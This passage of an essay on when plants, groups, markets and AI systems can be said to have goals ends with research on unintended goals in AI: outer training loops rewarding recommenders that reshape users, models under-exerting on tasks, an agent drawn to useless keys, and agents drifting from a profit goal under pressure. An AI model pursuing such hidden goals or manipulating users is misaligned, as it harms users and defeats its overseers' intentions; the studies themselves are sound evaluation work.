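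The experiments on thickness have other problems. The thin pole's medians all match those for the pole in the first experiment, so the two comparisons probably share a group of plants and don't confirm each other independently. The groups were small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which are appropriate only if they had predicted the direction of the effect. Monkeys and people open their hands wider for thick objects, but the peas opened their tendrils less for the thick pole. Guerra and colleagues explain that thick supports take more energy to hold, so the plants may have been saving energy. That may be right, but if the tendrils had opened wider for the thick pole, the researchers could have cited the resemblance to animals instead.

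Raja and colleagues object to modeling a tendril on an animal's wrist and fingers, and present their own measurements as free of that bias. The objection is reasonable, but a speed in millimeters per minute means the same thing whether or not we compare the tendril to a finger.

Later work on peas suggests a simpler explanation. *Kinematic Evidence of Root-to-Shoot Signaling for the Coding of Support Thickness* concludes that a pea registers a support's thickness through signals between its roots and the parts above ground. *When two become one* mentions that the roots may touch the buried part of the support. If they do, what looks like anticipation on a camera above the soil is a response to touch, which an observer would see by watching the roots too. Root contact would also explain why photographs had no effect, since a photograph on a wall has nothing underground.

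In *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants*, Guerra, Bruno and colleagues (2024) compared the movements of successive leaves on the same plant. They suggest that a pea perfects its reach by trial and error, with each leaf passing information to the next. Testing this would require watching several leaves develop, because a record of one leaf contains only one trial.

### Reflexes and goals

Many botanists are unimpressed by this kind of research. In *Plant cognition after Darwin*, Pecere (2026) reports that a substantial part of the scientific community rejects claims of plant intelligence because the evidence is insufficient and plants have no nervous system. He adds that the matter was already controversial in the nineteenth century.

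Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, argue that plants only follow trails of stimuli and that their growth is preprogrammed to do so. They contrast this with an experiment on hunting spiders. From the top of a cylinder, each spider could see prey on one of two perches. It then had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and choose between two winding routes. The spiders usually took the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one, even though the prey was sealed in plastic and left no scent to follow. Mallatt and colleagues say that nobody has shown a plant finding its goal without a trail.

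However, they are arguing against plant consciousness. They accept a definition on which behavior is goal-directed if an evolved program leads the organism to an adaptive endpoint, and they call even a roundworm's search for bacteria goal-directed. So someone who says "it is only a growth reflex" and someone who says "it is seeking a support" may agree on all the facts. The objection counts against the plant having a plan or an experience, but not against it steering, since a homing torpedo also only follows a trail of sound.

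Some enthusiasts claim that plants do more than steer. *Motor cognition in plants* says that peas purposefully modulate their behavior to achieve their goals, and *Can Plants Move Like Animals?* suggests that climbing plants might represent actions by their perceivable consequences. Faster tendril movement or more regular turning does not show that a plant represents anything.

### What the three tests find

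A turning shoot complicates the disturbance test because it moves toward a pole for half of every turn, even if the pole has no effect on it. Someone who watched a bean for 50 minutes could see it approach the pole the whole time. The observer should instead track the center of the shoot's circles over several turns. Moving the pole partway through also helps, because a shoot bending toward a lamp will seem to be heading for any pole on the lamp's side.

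Darwin let a *Ceropegia* wind around a stick and withdrew the stick eleven hours later. By the end of the day the shoot had straightened and begun to turn again. The turning persisted, but a motor left running would also keep turning, so persistence alone does not show that the plant has a goal. Twining plants also have little plasticity in dealing with supports. A *Wistaria* could not wind around a post five or six inches thick, even with Darwin's help.

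The strongest case is dodder (*Cuscuta*), a parasitic vine whose seedlings die unless they soon attach to a host. According to Gianoli, experiments have shown that the seedlings grow toward light with the color balance that green plants produce, and that in darkness they can find a host by the chemicals it gives off. Because they can reach a host by more than one kind of signal, the disturbance test gives good grounds for ascribing a goal to them. But in a greenhouse experiment with *Ipomoea* vines, a similar color signal had no relation to which stakes or corn plants the vines climbed.

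Peas fall somewhere between dodder and the hop. A nearby pole probably changes how they move, but it is less clear that they correct their course toward it. Moving the pole would test that, and a barrier between the roots and the buried part of the pole would help show how the peas sense it.

For the intentional stance, the answer depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. Over a few hours, a mechanistic explanation predicts more. Saying that Darwin's *Ceropegia* "wants to get past the stick" predicts that it will try again, but the growth explanation also predicts when it will spring away and in which direction. Mallatt and colleagues similarly describe amoebas that find their way through mazes toward an attractive chemical. The amoebas break down the chemical around them and follow the gradient this creates, which can look like planning. Someone who knows the mechanism can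 also predict that an amoeba unable to break down the chemical would get lost.

Ascribing a goal becomes more useful over a season. An observer who says that vines want to reach the light and keep their leaves can predict that *Monstera* will turn around once it finds a tree, and that a vine will delay expanding its leaves while its leading shoot is still searching for a support. The ascription also fits Gianoli's report that several vines twine faster after losing leaf tissue, although their stems don't grow faster. Different mechanisms produce these behaviors, and a model of one turning stem predicts none of them. Natural selection explains why a vine would have these mechanisms without the vine thinking about light, much as it explains Dennett's cautious apple trees. On his view, the ascription is still worth making because it predicts several kinds of behavior at once.

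A goal score requires a record of choices, which *Decision-Making Underlying Support-Searching in Pea Plants* provides. Nine peas each had a thin and a thick support nearby. Eight went for the thin one, and the ninth tried to hold the thick one and fell. If we treat the nine plants as nine choices by one policy, the score for "reach the thin support" is (8/9) ln(8/9) + (1/9) ln(1/9) + ln 2, or 0.34 nats per choice and 3.1 nats in all. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because it uses the same nine plants to estimate how strong the preference is. If an observer starts by treating every strength of preference, in either direction, as equally likely, the evidence for a preference is 1.7 nats, or odds of nearly 6 to 1.

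Eight or more of nine plants would choose the thin support by luck only about 2 percent of the time, so chance is not a very good explanation. But both calculations compare the peas with a plant that picks a support at random, with equal odds. A fairer comparison would be with a plant that circles without sensing either support and ends up on whichever one its tendrils can hold. Because tendrils have trouble holding thick supports, that plant would often end up on the thin one too. The researchers report that the eight peas began moving toward the thin support while they were still too small to reach it, so the direction of that early movement is better evidence of a goal than where the plants ended up.

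## Organizations and markets: goals of the whole and of the parts

Unlike a pea plant, a company consists of people with goals of their own, so an observer who ascribes a goal to the company has to ask how it relates to theirs. Every member of a group may have a clear goal while the group has none, and a group may reliably produce an outcome that no member is aiming at.

### A council that goes in circles

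Suppose a town council with three members has money for an arena (A), a bridge (B) or a clinic (C).

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cho | C | A | B |

Ana and Cho prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cho prefer C to A. The council therefore votes two to one for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. These votes form a majority cycle, which fits no ranking even though each member has a consistent one. If three members ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent, would produce a cycle.

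Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three projects built. If the council first votes between the arena and the bridge and then puts the winner against the clinic, it builds the clinic. If it starts with the bridge against the clinic, it builds the arena, and if it starts with the clinic against the arena, it builds the bridge. An observer who saw only the last vote in the first case might conclude that the council wanted a clinic.

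Suppose the council votes on each pair equally often. Each member's votes get the maximum goal score of 0.69 nats per vote, because the member's ranking predicts all of them. The council scores zero for every goal that gives the three projects fixed values. It chooses each project a third of the time, as it would on average by tossing coins, so it does no better than chance whatever the values are. But an observer who saw only votes between A and B would give the council 0.69. A longer record that included the other pairs would correct this mistake.

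Someone determined to find a goal could describe the options more finely and say that the council values "the arena when the alternative is the bridge". Descriptions like this fit every vote because they just restate the votes.

### The discursive dilemma

Groups can also be inconsistent about facts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho, the directors of a bakery, are considering a second shop. They all agree that they should open it if and only if there is enough demand and the company can afford it.

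| | Is there enough demand? | Can we afford it? | Should we open it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cho | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for opening the shop and rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the board took one of these votes each month, someone who attended only one meeting would not notice the inconsistency.

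Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) is the standard work on the subject, proved that the problem is general. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of opinions, give all members equal weight, treat every question the same way, and always produce consistent answers. To be reliably consistent, a group has to let its answer to one question depend on what its members think about other questions. The bakery's board, for example, could vote only on demand and cost and derive its decision from those votes. It would then open the shop, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

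List and Pettit conclude that a group can be an agent in its own right only if its procedure does not simply copy the majority views of its members. This doesn't require a mysterious group mind, because the directors' opinions still settle what the board does. But an observer who knows only how many directors want the shop can't predict the decision.

Several philosophers think this conclusion goes too far. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, finds that the argument has an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention, and rejects the claim that group agency is irreducible. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the conditions in such proofs can't naturally be read as descriptions of real groups. The bakery's directors would probably talk before voting, and Ben might persuade Cho that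 there is enough demand.

Members may also vote strategically. Ben opposes the shop because of its cost, but he knows he will lose the vote on cost. If he votes "no" on demand instead, he and Cho form a majority and the shop does not open. The board's official view is then that demand is too low, though two of its three directors disagree. An observer who treated the board as a single agent would look for bad news about demand and find none.

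List and Pettit argue that we should treat groups as agents because we need to do so to explain what groups do. Another objection is that this gives observers a reason to use the idea, but whether a company is an agent should depend on the company. The objection is right if it means that explanatory convenience alone doesn't settle whether a group is an agent. But whether an explanation is useful also depends on the group. For example, nobody could usefully explain the council's cycle by what the council wants.

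### Current work on group agency

Philosophers still disagree about whether group agents exist. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the most systematic recent defense of group agents is List's account, which treats the agency of firms, courts and states as real. Opponents reply that a collective can have only the combined agency of its members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions.

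People who accept that groups can be agents disagree about what group agents are. In *Constituted Group Agents*, Berrutti Bartesaghi (2026) argues that members constitute a group without being parts of it. One reason to distinguish constituting a group from being part of it is that a director's hand is part of the director but hardly part of the board. *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure* (2026) argues that List and Pettit's theory implies that being a good corporate agent is connected to having an egalitarian structure.

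*Internally Conflicted Group Agents* (2026) challenges the demand for coherence that makes the discursive dilemma seem so serious, pointing out that we still treat groups as agents despite lasting internal conflict. This seems right when the conflict is limited. A company whose sales staff promise fast delivery while its accountants cut stock is still trying to sell things. The council's cycle is different because it leaves no overall preference from which to predict the next vote.

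*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a measure of how well a group can be described as a single agent, based on whether treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does, including after someone changes the members' preferences. In the paper's simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on how much pollution to allow. Each citizen benefits from domestic pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. The researchers reduce some citizens' preference for pollution, as a tax might, and try to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with the same kind of preferences as a citizen.

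| How a country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when assuming nothing changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens report what each level is worth to them, and payments reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first method picks the level with the greatest total value to the citizens. Adding up preferences of this form gives another preference of the same form, so such a country behaves like a large citizen. The random method does badly partly because nobody can predict which citizen will decide. An observer who predicted the average of many such decisions might get a better result.

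The comparison is lenient because assuming that nothing changes is a weak baseline, and the successful method also uses a neural network that receives the changes made to all 1,000 citizens. A fairer test would compare the method with a similar network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents.

### When a market behaves like one shopper

Economists often treat all the consumers in a market as one "representative" consumer with preferences and a budget. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) describes W. M. Gorman's 1953 question of when total demand is the same as one consumer's demand, however income is distributed. This requires that an extra dollar lead everyone, rich or poor, to buy the same additional things.

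Suppose Ana spends 30 cents of every extra dollar on coffee, and Ben spends 70 cents. If $100 moves from Ana to Ben, their total spending on coffee rises by $40, although prices, total income and both people's tastes stay the same. A single consumer with fixed tastes would not spend more on coffee under those conditions. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, say it is fair to conclude that Gorman's representative consumer "almost never exists".

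The case is more promising when each person has a fixed share of total income and always divides it in the same way, however large it is. A representative consumer then exists even if people's tastes differ. If Ana has $100 and spends 30 percent of it on coffee, and Ben has $300 and spends 70 percent, together they behave like one person with $400 who spends 60 percent on coffee. If their incomes were reversed, the figure would fall to 40 percent. The representative consumer would seem to want coffee less, although Ana's and Ben's tastes had not changed. Shares of income change little in a week but may change a lot over decades, so "the market wants coffee" is safer as a short-term description.

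Without these assumptions, even two people with fixed incomes may not buy, in total, what one shopper with consistent preferences would. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $10. Ana always buys four coffees and spends the rest on books, while Ben always buys four books and spends the rest on coffee.

| Prices | Ana buys | Ben buys | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee $1, books $2 | 4 coffees, 3 books | 2 coffees, 4 books | 6 coffees, 7 books |
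| Coffee $2, books $1 | 4 coffees, 2 books | 3 coffees, 4 books | 7 coffees, 6 books |

At the first prices, they could have bought the second basket for $19 and kept a dollar, and at the second prices, they could have bought the first basket for $19. A single shopper who behaved this way would seem to prefer each basket to the other. Ana and Ben each have an obvious goal, but no goal of the pair explains what they buy together.

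In 1973 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how general this problem is. They studied economies in which people get their income by selling things they own, so a change in prices also changes incomes. Total demand in such an economy can respond to prices in almost any way, apart from some bookkeeping rules, such as that purchases and sales must have equal value. *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) explains that there is still a set of prices at which supply equals demand, but there may be several such sets, and the market may not return to one after a disturbance. According to *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024), there would be only one such set if the economy were equivalent to one consumer with standard preferences.

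"The market is trying to reach equilibrium" may therefore be a poor description even if every trader is rational. A market with several equilibria could resemble a marble in a bowl with several hollows, which rolls back after a small push but settles somewhere else after a larger one. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, concludes that treating diverse people as a single representative individual is unjustified and usually misleading. The theorem shows only what can happen, so a particular market may be much better behaved, and an observer has to examine that market to find out.

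*Beyond the Mean* (2024) points out that a representative consumer can predict demand perfectly without reflecting what is good for the people it represents. Its apparent goal is a summary of their purchases, and purchases that look good for the representative consumer may be bad for many of those people.

### Traders who bid at random

A market can also appear to have a goal that its traders lack. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. Sunder's students in a course on program trading had wanted their programs to compete against one of his. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the strategy he and Gode wrote took one line of code.

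Each market had six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer privately knew what a unit was worth to them, and each seller privately knew what it would cost to supply. Traders could make or improve offers at any time, and a trade took place when a bid met or exceeded an asking price. The human traders, who were business students, had four minutes per session, while the programs had 30 seconds (Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*).

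The unconstrained programs chose any price from 1 to 200 at random. The constrained programs also chose at random, but a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it, and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Neither kind remembered anything or tried to make a large profit.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the percentage of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. If a unit is worth $140 to the buyer and costs the seller $30, the gain is $110 whatever price they agree on. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) gives the results for five markets with different values and costs.

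| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained programs | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Constrained programs | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Humans | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained programs did about as well as people in four markets and better in the fifth. Sunder says he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. Ninety percent efficiency is less impressive than it sounds, because the unconstrained programs also reached it in two of the markets. The best evidence that the constraint matters comes from Market 4, where it doubled efficiency.

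A buyer who values a unit highly tends to bid high, even when bidding at random, and a seller with low costs tends to ask for little. These two usually trade with each other first and then leave the market. Prices then seem to settle because the remaining traders have a narrower range to agree on. In one example, the best-matched buyer and seller can trade at any price from 30 to 140, but the last pair can trade only between 55 and 65. The theoretical equilibrium price is between 55 and 60.

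*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still draws the lesson that market efficiency comes mainly from market structure rather than from the sophistication of traders. Critics have accepted much of the efficiency result but disputed its cause and whether prices converge.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that refusing to lose money is a rule about the trader's own behavior rather than a constraint imposed by the market. Gode and Sunder call it a budget constraint, but a buyer with $100 who values something at $60 can afford to bid $80. No market organizer would know the buyer's valuation or have any reason to forbid the bid. The programs therefore do have a very simple preference, which is to avoid losses. This is a strong objection to the claim that the market creates order out of nothing, but it doesn't challenge the finding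 that traders who merely avoid losses can together achieve nearly all the possible gains.

Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices in such markets never settled as they did among people. The median standard deviation of prices within a session was 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for humans. It was 1.74 for programs that learned from earlier offers, so programs need some learning, but only a little, to reproduce what people do. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten had earlier argued that the programs' average price comes close to equilibrium only if the supply and demand curves are about equally steep.

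A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the result depends crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the market's rules. Cleverer traders can make a market less efficient. The winning program in a 1990 tournament waited while others negotiated and then took the deal. When such programs became the majority, efficiency fell because too few traders were left to negotiate.

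### Does a company maximize profit?

An observer applying the disturbance test to a company has to separate the company's own corrections from those that come from its surroundings. Suppose a chain of coffee shops earns $10 million a quarter until higher bean prices add $4 million to its quarterly costs. Three quarters later, after changing suppliers and raising its prices, it earns $9 million. If it would still be earning $6 million without those changes, it has corrected 75 percent of the disturbance. An observer who watched for only one quarter would have seen just the drop in earnings.

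A push in the other direction is more revealing. If cheaper beans save the chain $4 million, a company that maximizes profit should try to keep all of it, while one that only wants a comfortable $10 million may let its costs creep up until the gain is gone. Returning to the same profit after both pushes is therefore evidence against maximizing. But competitors who also have cheaper beans may cut their prices and force the chain to do the same. The market would then have brought profit back to $10 million, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the company wanted no more than that.

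The claim that a company maximizes profit also needs a time horizon. Suppose the chain can cut its research budget by $10 million this quarter, but doing so would reduce profit by $3 million at the end of each of the next ten years. The cut maximizes this quarter's profit but loses $20 million over the decade. An observer could say the company is maximizing profit over ten years if the company discounts future profit by at least about 27 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar in ten years is worth nine cents today, so the company would barely have a ten-year goal.

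A record of choices can show which horizon fits better. Suppose the company makes 40 decisions, each between two options. In 20 of them, one option is better for both the quarter and the decade, and the company always chooses it. In the other 20, the horizons conflict, and the company favors the quarter 12 times and the decade 8 times.

| Candidate goal | Choices that fit | Goal score (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
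| Profit this quarter | 32 of 40 | 7.7 |
| Profit over the decade | 28 of 40 | 3.3 |
| Both, with slightly more weight on the quarter | All 20 without a conflict, 12 of 20 with one | 14.3 |

If an observer considered only the first two goals, the company would seem short-sighted from its record. The mixed goal predicts much better, even allowing for the extra freedom to choose the weights. The evidence about horizons comes from the 20 conflicts, which split 12 to 8, close to chance.

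A company may also have no consistent horizon because its owners have different ones. Suppose a board averages the valuations of two shareholders with equal influence. A dollar a year from now is worth 50 cents today to the first and 90 cents to the second, and each applies their own discount rate to every later year. The board can take $100 million now or $135 million next year. The $135 million is worth $67.5 million today to the first shareholder and $121.5 million to the second, or $94.5 million on average, so the board takes the $100 million now.

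If the choice is between $100 million in ten years and $135 million in eleven, the averages are $17.5 million and $21.2 million, and the board prefers to wait. Ten years later, facing the first choice again, it will change its mind. The shareholders never change theirs, since the first always wants the earlier payment and the second the later one. At long horizons the impatient shareholder hardly cares about either payment, so the average mostly reflects the patient one's valuation. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show more generally that a single agent with the same kind of preferences as a population exists only under strong restrictions.

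The intentional stance is most useful when it doesn't matter exactly who does what. If the manager who negotiates with bean suppliers resigns, an observer can expect a successor to look for cheap beans too. Similarly, many different bodily movements could have placed the stock order in Dennett's example. The stance is less useful when the outcome depends on one director's vote, as Ben's maneuver shows.

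Over decades, an industry can seem full of profit maximizers even if it isn't, because companies that lose money tend to close. Among 1,000 companies that each had an even chance of a profit or a loss each year, about 31 would make a profit five years running by luck. To distinguish luck from the pursuit of profit, an observer has to follow companies from the start, including the ones that fail.

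### What does a price system correct for?

A price system needs a different outcome variable, because it does not always bring back the same price. If frost destroys half the coffee crop, a return to the old price would leave many buyers without coffee. A working market restores the balance between the amount people want to buy and the amount they want to sell. A change in supply changes the price at which the two balance, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature.

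Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, ran what amounts to a disturbance test. In ordinary experiments, supply and demand run down as traders finish their business, which is why prices seem to converge when the traders are random programs. Brewer and colleagues removed this effect by having the computer offer each opportunity to buy or sell to another student as soon as one of the 16 students had used it. They also changed the values and costs without warning.

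In the first market, the simplest theory predicted a price between 55 and 60. The first 100 trades averaged 81.2 and the last 93 averaged 63.4, while the variance of prices fell from 85.5 to 6.5. When the experimenters raised the predicted price to between 180 and 185, the students' prices rose, most often to around 170. A theory that accounted for how quickly offers circulated fitted the prices better. Random programs' prices did not converge in about 1.5 million trades per market, and their variance stayed high.

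How long one watches thus affects the verdict on the random programs. Prices approach equilibrium within an ordinary session but scatter again at the start of the next, because the programs learn nothing. Human traders correct over a longer period, though not after every disturbance. In one of Vernon Smith's early experiments, a fall in demand failed to bring the price down to its predicted level.

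To score a market for a goal, the observer has to decide what counts as the market's choice. Suppose two programs want the same unit, which is worth $100 to one and $60 to the other. Each bids a random amount up to its own value, and the higher bid wins. The program that values the unit more gets it 70 percent of the time, so the goal "the unit should go to whoever values it most" scores 0.08 nats per sale. The expected efficiency is 88 percent, compared with 80 percent for a coin toss. A single sale can therefore give little evidence of a goal even when the market is efficient, though over 100 sales the total would be 8.2 nats.

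On the intentional stance, it is useful to say that a well-designed market seeks gains from trade, because an observer can then predict high efficiency without following every bid. But an observer who knows the auction's rules can predict much the same from its design. Attributing a goal to the market helps prediction most when the market faces a change its designers didn't plan for. People can adapt to such a change, unlike the random programs.

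### A goal that nobody represents

One objection is that a market has no goal because nothing in it represents one. A company can record its goals in budgets, plans and minutes of meetings. Traders in a market know what they want for themselves, but none of them needs to know the equilibrium price or care about efficiency.

This objection is decisive for List and Pettit because they require an agent to have something like beliefs and desires of its own. In *The Ontology of Group Agency*, Porello, Bottazzi and Ferrario value List and Pettit's account because it separates organizations from aggregates of individuals. The bakery's board can qualify as an agent on this account, but a crowd of people buying bread can't.

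The disturbance test does not require the system to represent its goal. Dennett can also accept a goal that is not represented inside the system, though Fodor would require the representation. The goal score depends only on behavior, so it may be positive for a market whose traders are all random. Someone who requires negative feedback in addition to the disturbance test has to find a signal from which traders can learn about the imbalance. Human traders can learn about it from unsold stock and rejected bids, but the random programs do not respond to either.

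Kenton and colleagues' test, which changes what a system's actions bring about, gives the clearest negative result for the random programs. If the lower bid now wins, the two programs go on bidding as before, and 70 percent of the time the unit goes to the buyer who values it less. Human bidders would soon change their bids. As with the thermostat and the reversed heater, the programs' market shows a goal only if the observer includes the designers, who would have written different rules.

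Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if the members of a group follow rules that never change with circumstances, the group can be an agent only in a trivial sense, provided that the description of the group distinguishes all the situations it responds to. By this definition, a market of random programs has no goal, even when it is 99.9 percent efficient. The theorem doesn't rule out that a market of people is an agent, because people do change their rules. Whether such a market is a single agent depends on whether treating it as one predicts what it does.

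## Looking for unintended goals in a single AI system

A market of random programs shows a goal only if the observer counts its designers as part of it. An observer of a single AI system must also decide what to include, because at least four things might have the goal. The trained network is a fixed set of numbers that turns text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of one. The character is whoever seems to be speaking in the text the network produces, usually a helpful assistant. The agent is the network plus software that gives it a task, tools and a memory. The training process, including the people who run it, adjusts the network.

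Developers disagree about which of these "agent" means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast OpenAI's definition, based on accomplishing tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that books a flight might meet the first definition but not the second. Lassiter and Bent also treat goal-directed behavior and consistency over time as separate properties, so a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

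### Units and clocks

An observer also has to choose a clock.

| Clock | One step | What an observer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | A word or part of a word | Whether the network favors some continuations |
| Action | A command or a message | Whether the next move fits the instructions |
| Episode | One task, from instructions to finish | Whether the agent finds another way when one is blocked |
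| Deployment | All the tasks of several weeks or months | Whether thousands of tasks lean the same way |

Some goals are visible at only one timescale. For example, a shopping assistant might pick its maker's brand 55 percent of the time when two products are equally good. Nobody could find fault with any single conversation, but over 10,000 such conversations it would pick that brand about 5,500 times. If it were equally likely to pick either product, the count would almost never be more than 200 away from 5,000.

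A verdict that is right about one unit may also be wrong about another. If a network writes both sides of a haggle over a used car, the buyer pushes the price down, the seller pushes it up, and each recovers from the other's tricks. Both characters have a goal, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has either goal. Similarly, an agent may keep a file of notes that includes "still need the administrator's password". The agent will resume looking for the password tomorrow, but it will stop if somebody deletes that line, even though the network is the same in both cases.

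Kenton and colleagues count most programs trained by reinforcement learning as agents only when the training process is included, because that process can respond to things that the finished network does not respond to.

### A short-sighted learner in a longer loop

A slow process around a learner can give it a longer horizon than its designers intended. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that were supposed to optimize only for immediate reward. In their simplest test, one action gives more reward now, while the other gives less now but increases the reward in the next round.

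Suppose "take" earns 1 point at once and "invest" earns nothing now but 3 points in the next round. A learner that counts only the present round should always take, averaging 1 point per round, while one that always invests averages nearly 3.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. The loop compares scores over many rounds, so learners that happen to invest get copied. The learners often came to invest, although nobody had changed the reward that each one was trained on. Someone who read only the inner learner's code would have predicted that it would not invest.

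Krueger and colleagues were worried about systems such as news recommenders. A recommender can get more clicks by finding articles its readers like, or by turning them into readers who are easier to please. An outer loop can bring back the second method even when designers reward only the current click and believe they have ruled it out. One remedy the researchers tried was to move learners between environments, so that any later benefit from a learner's actions went to a different learner.

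*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training agents so that they gain nothing from influencing certain delicate things, such as a user's opinions. The practical lesson for testers is to ask how developers chose this version of the system over others, and over what period they compared the versions.

### Testing for the goal in the prompt

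Most experiments on language models measure how strongly a model pursues a goal it was given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does this with toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a typical error of 10 percent, so a careful builder measures each block several times and averages the results.

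The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its whole task. From this they worked out how tall a tower the model should manage, and then computed

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

With five blocks, picking two at random gives an average height of 15 centimeters, and always picking the tallest two gives 17.5. If a model measures well enough to average 17 but actually averages 16.5, it gains 1.5 centimeters over random picking when it could have gained 2, so it scores 0.75.

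Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Context length did not explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but did not bring it up to its full ability.

A low score may mean that the model is making only a weak effort to build a tall tower, or that it is also pursuing something else. The researchers mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish on time, which would compete with careful measuring. Someone looking for unintended goals could test for this by offering a command that takes ten measurements at once. A model that was keeping its answers short should then build taller towers, while one that didn't care about towers might not use the command.

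The same experiments contain something close to disturbance tests. In one, a tower of blocks falls partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. In another, the program replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well on this task as their abilities allowed. Both models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still works.

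### Looking at behavior and activations together

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines whether an agent's mistakes come from a weak goal or a poor picture of its surroundings. The agent, a language model called GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grids one square at a time toward a goal square. It chose the best available move 97 percent of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79 percent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

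Next the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67 percent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a small but clear case of an agent being drawn to something nobody asked for. Testing only grids with locked doors could not have revealed it, because the agent needs the key there.

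To see how the agent represented its surroundings, the researchers trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The reconstructions got roughly 70 percent of squares right and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so perhaps more than half of the agent's mistakes came from an inaccurate map. I would treat 58 percent as an upper limit, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed grid did.

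The result also depends on when the researchers looked. Before a model of this kind acts, it writes out some reasoning.

| What the program recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grid | 75% of squares | 60% of squares |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

For plans of five or more moves, the program did best with activations from before the reasoning. It still got all of the first five moves right only 7 percent of the time, compared with about once in a thousand tries for guessing. Someone who looked only at the moment before the action could conclude that the agent barely plans, and would miss the traces of a plan a few hundred tokens earlier. It is not yet known whether the agent uses the information the program recovered. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer of the network, the agent's behavior did not change.

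All of this assumes that the tester knows which goal to look for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, suggest a test that doesn't require this. They ask whether a policy would be close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations. So far they have tried this in toy environments. A high score would suggest that a system has a goal, but the tester would still have to find out which one.

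### Goals that drift

An agent may start with the right goal and lose it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to maximize profit while managing a simulated stock portfolio, and used news and messages from stakeholders to pressure them to favor lower emissions. When an agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share of the money in the wrong stocks for its assigned goal.

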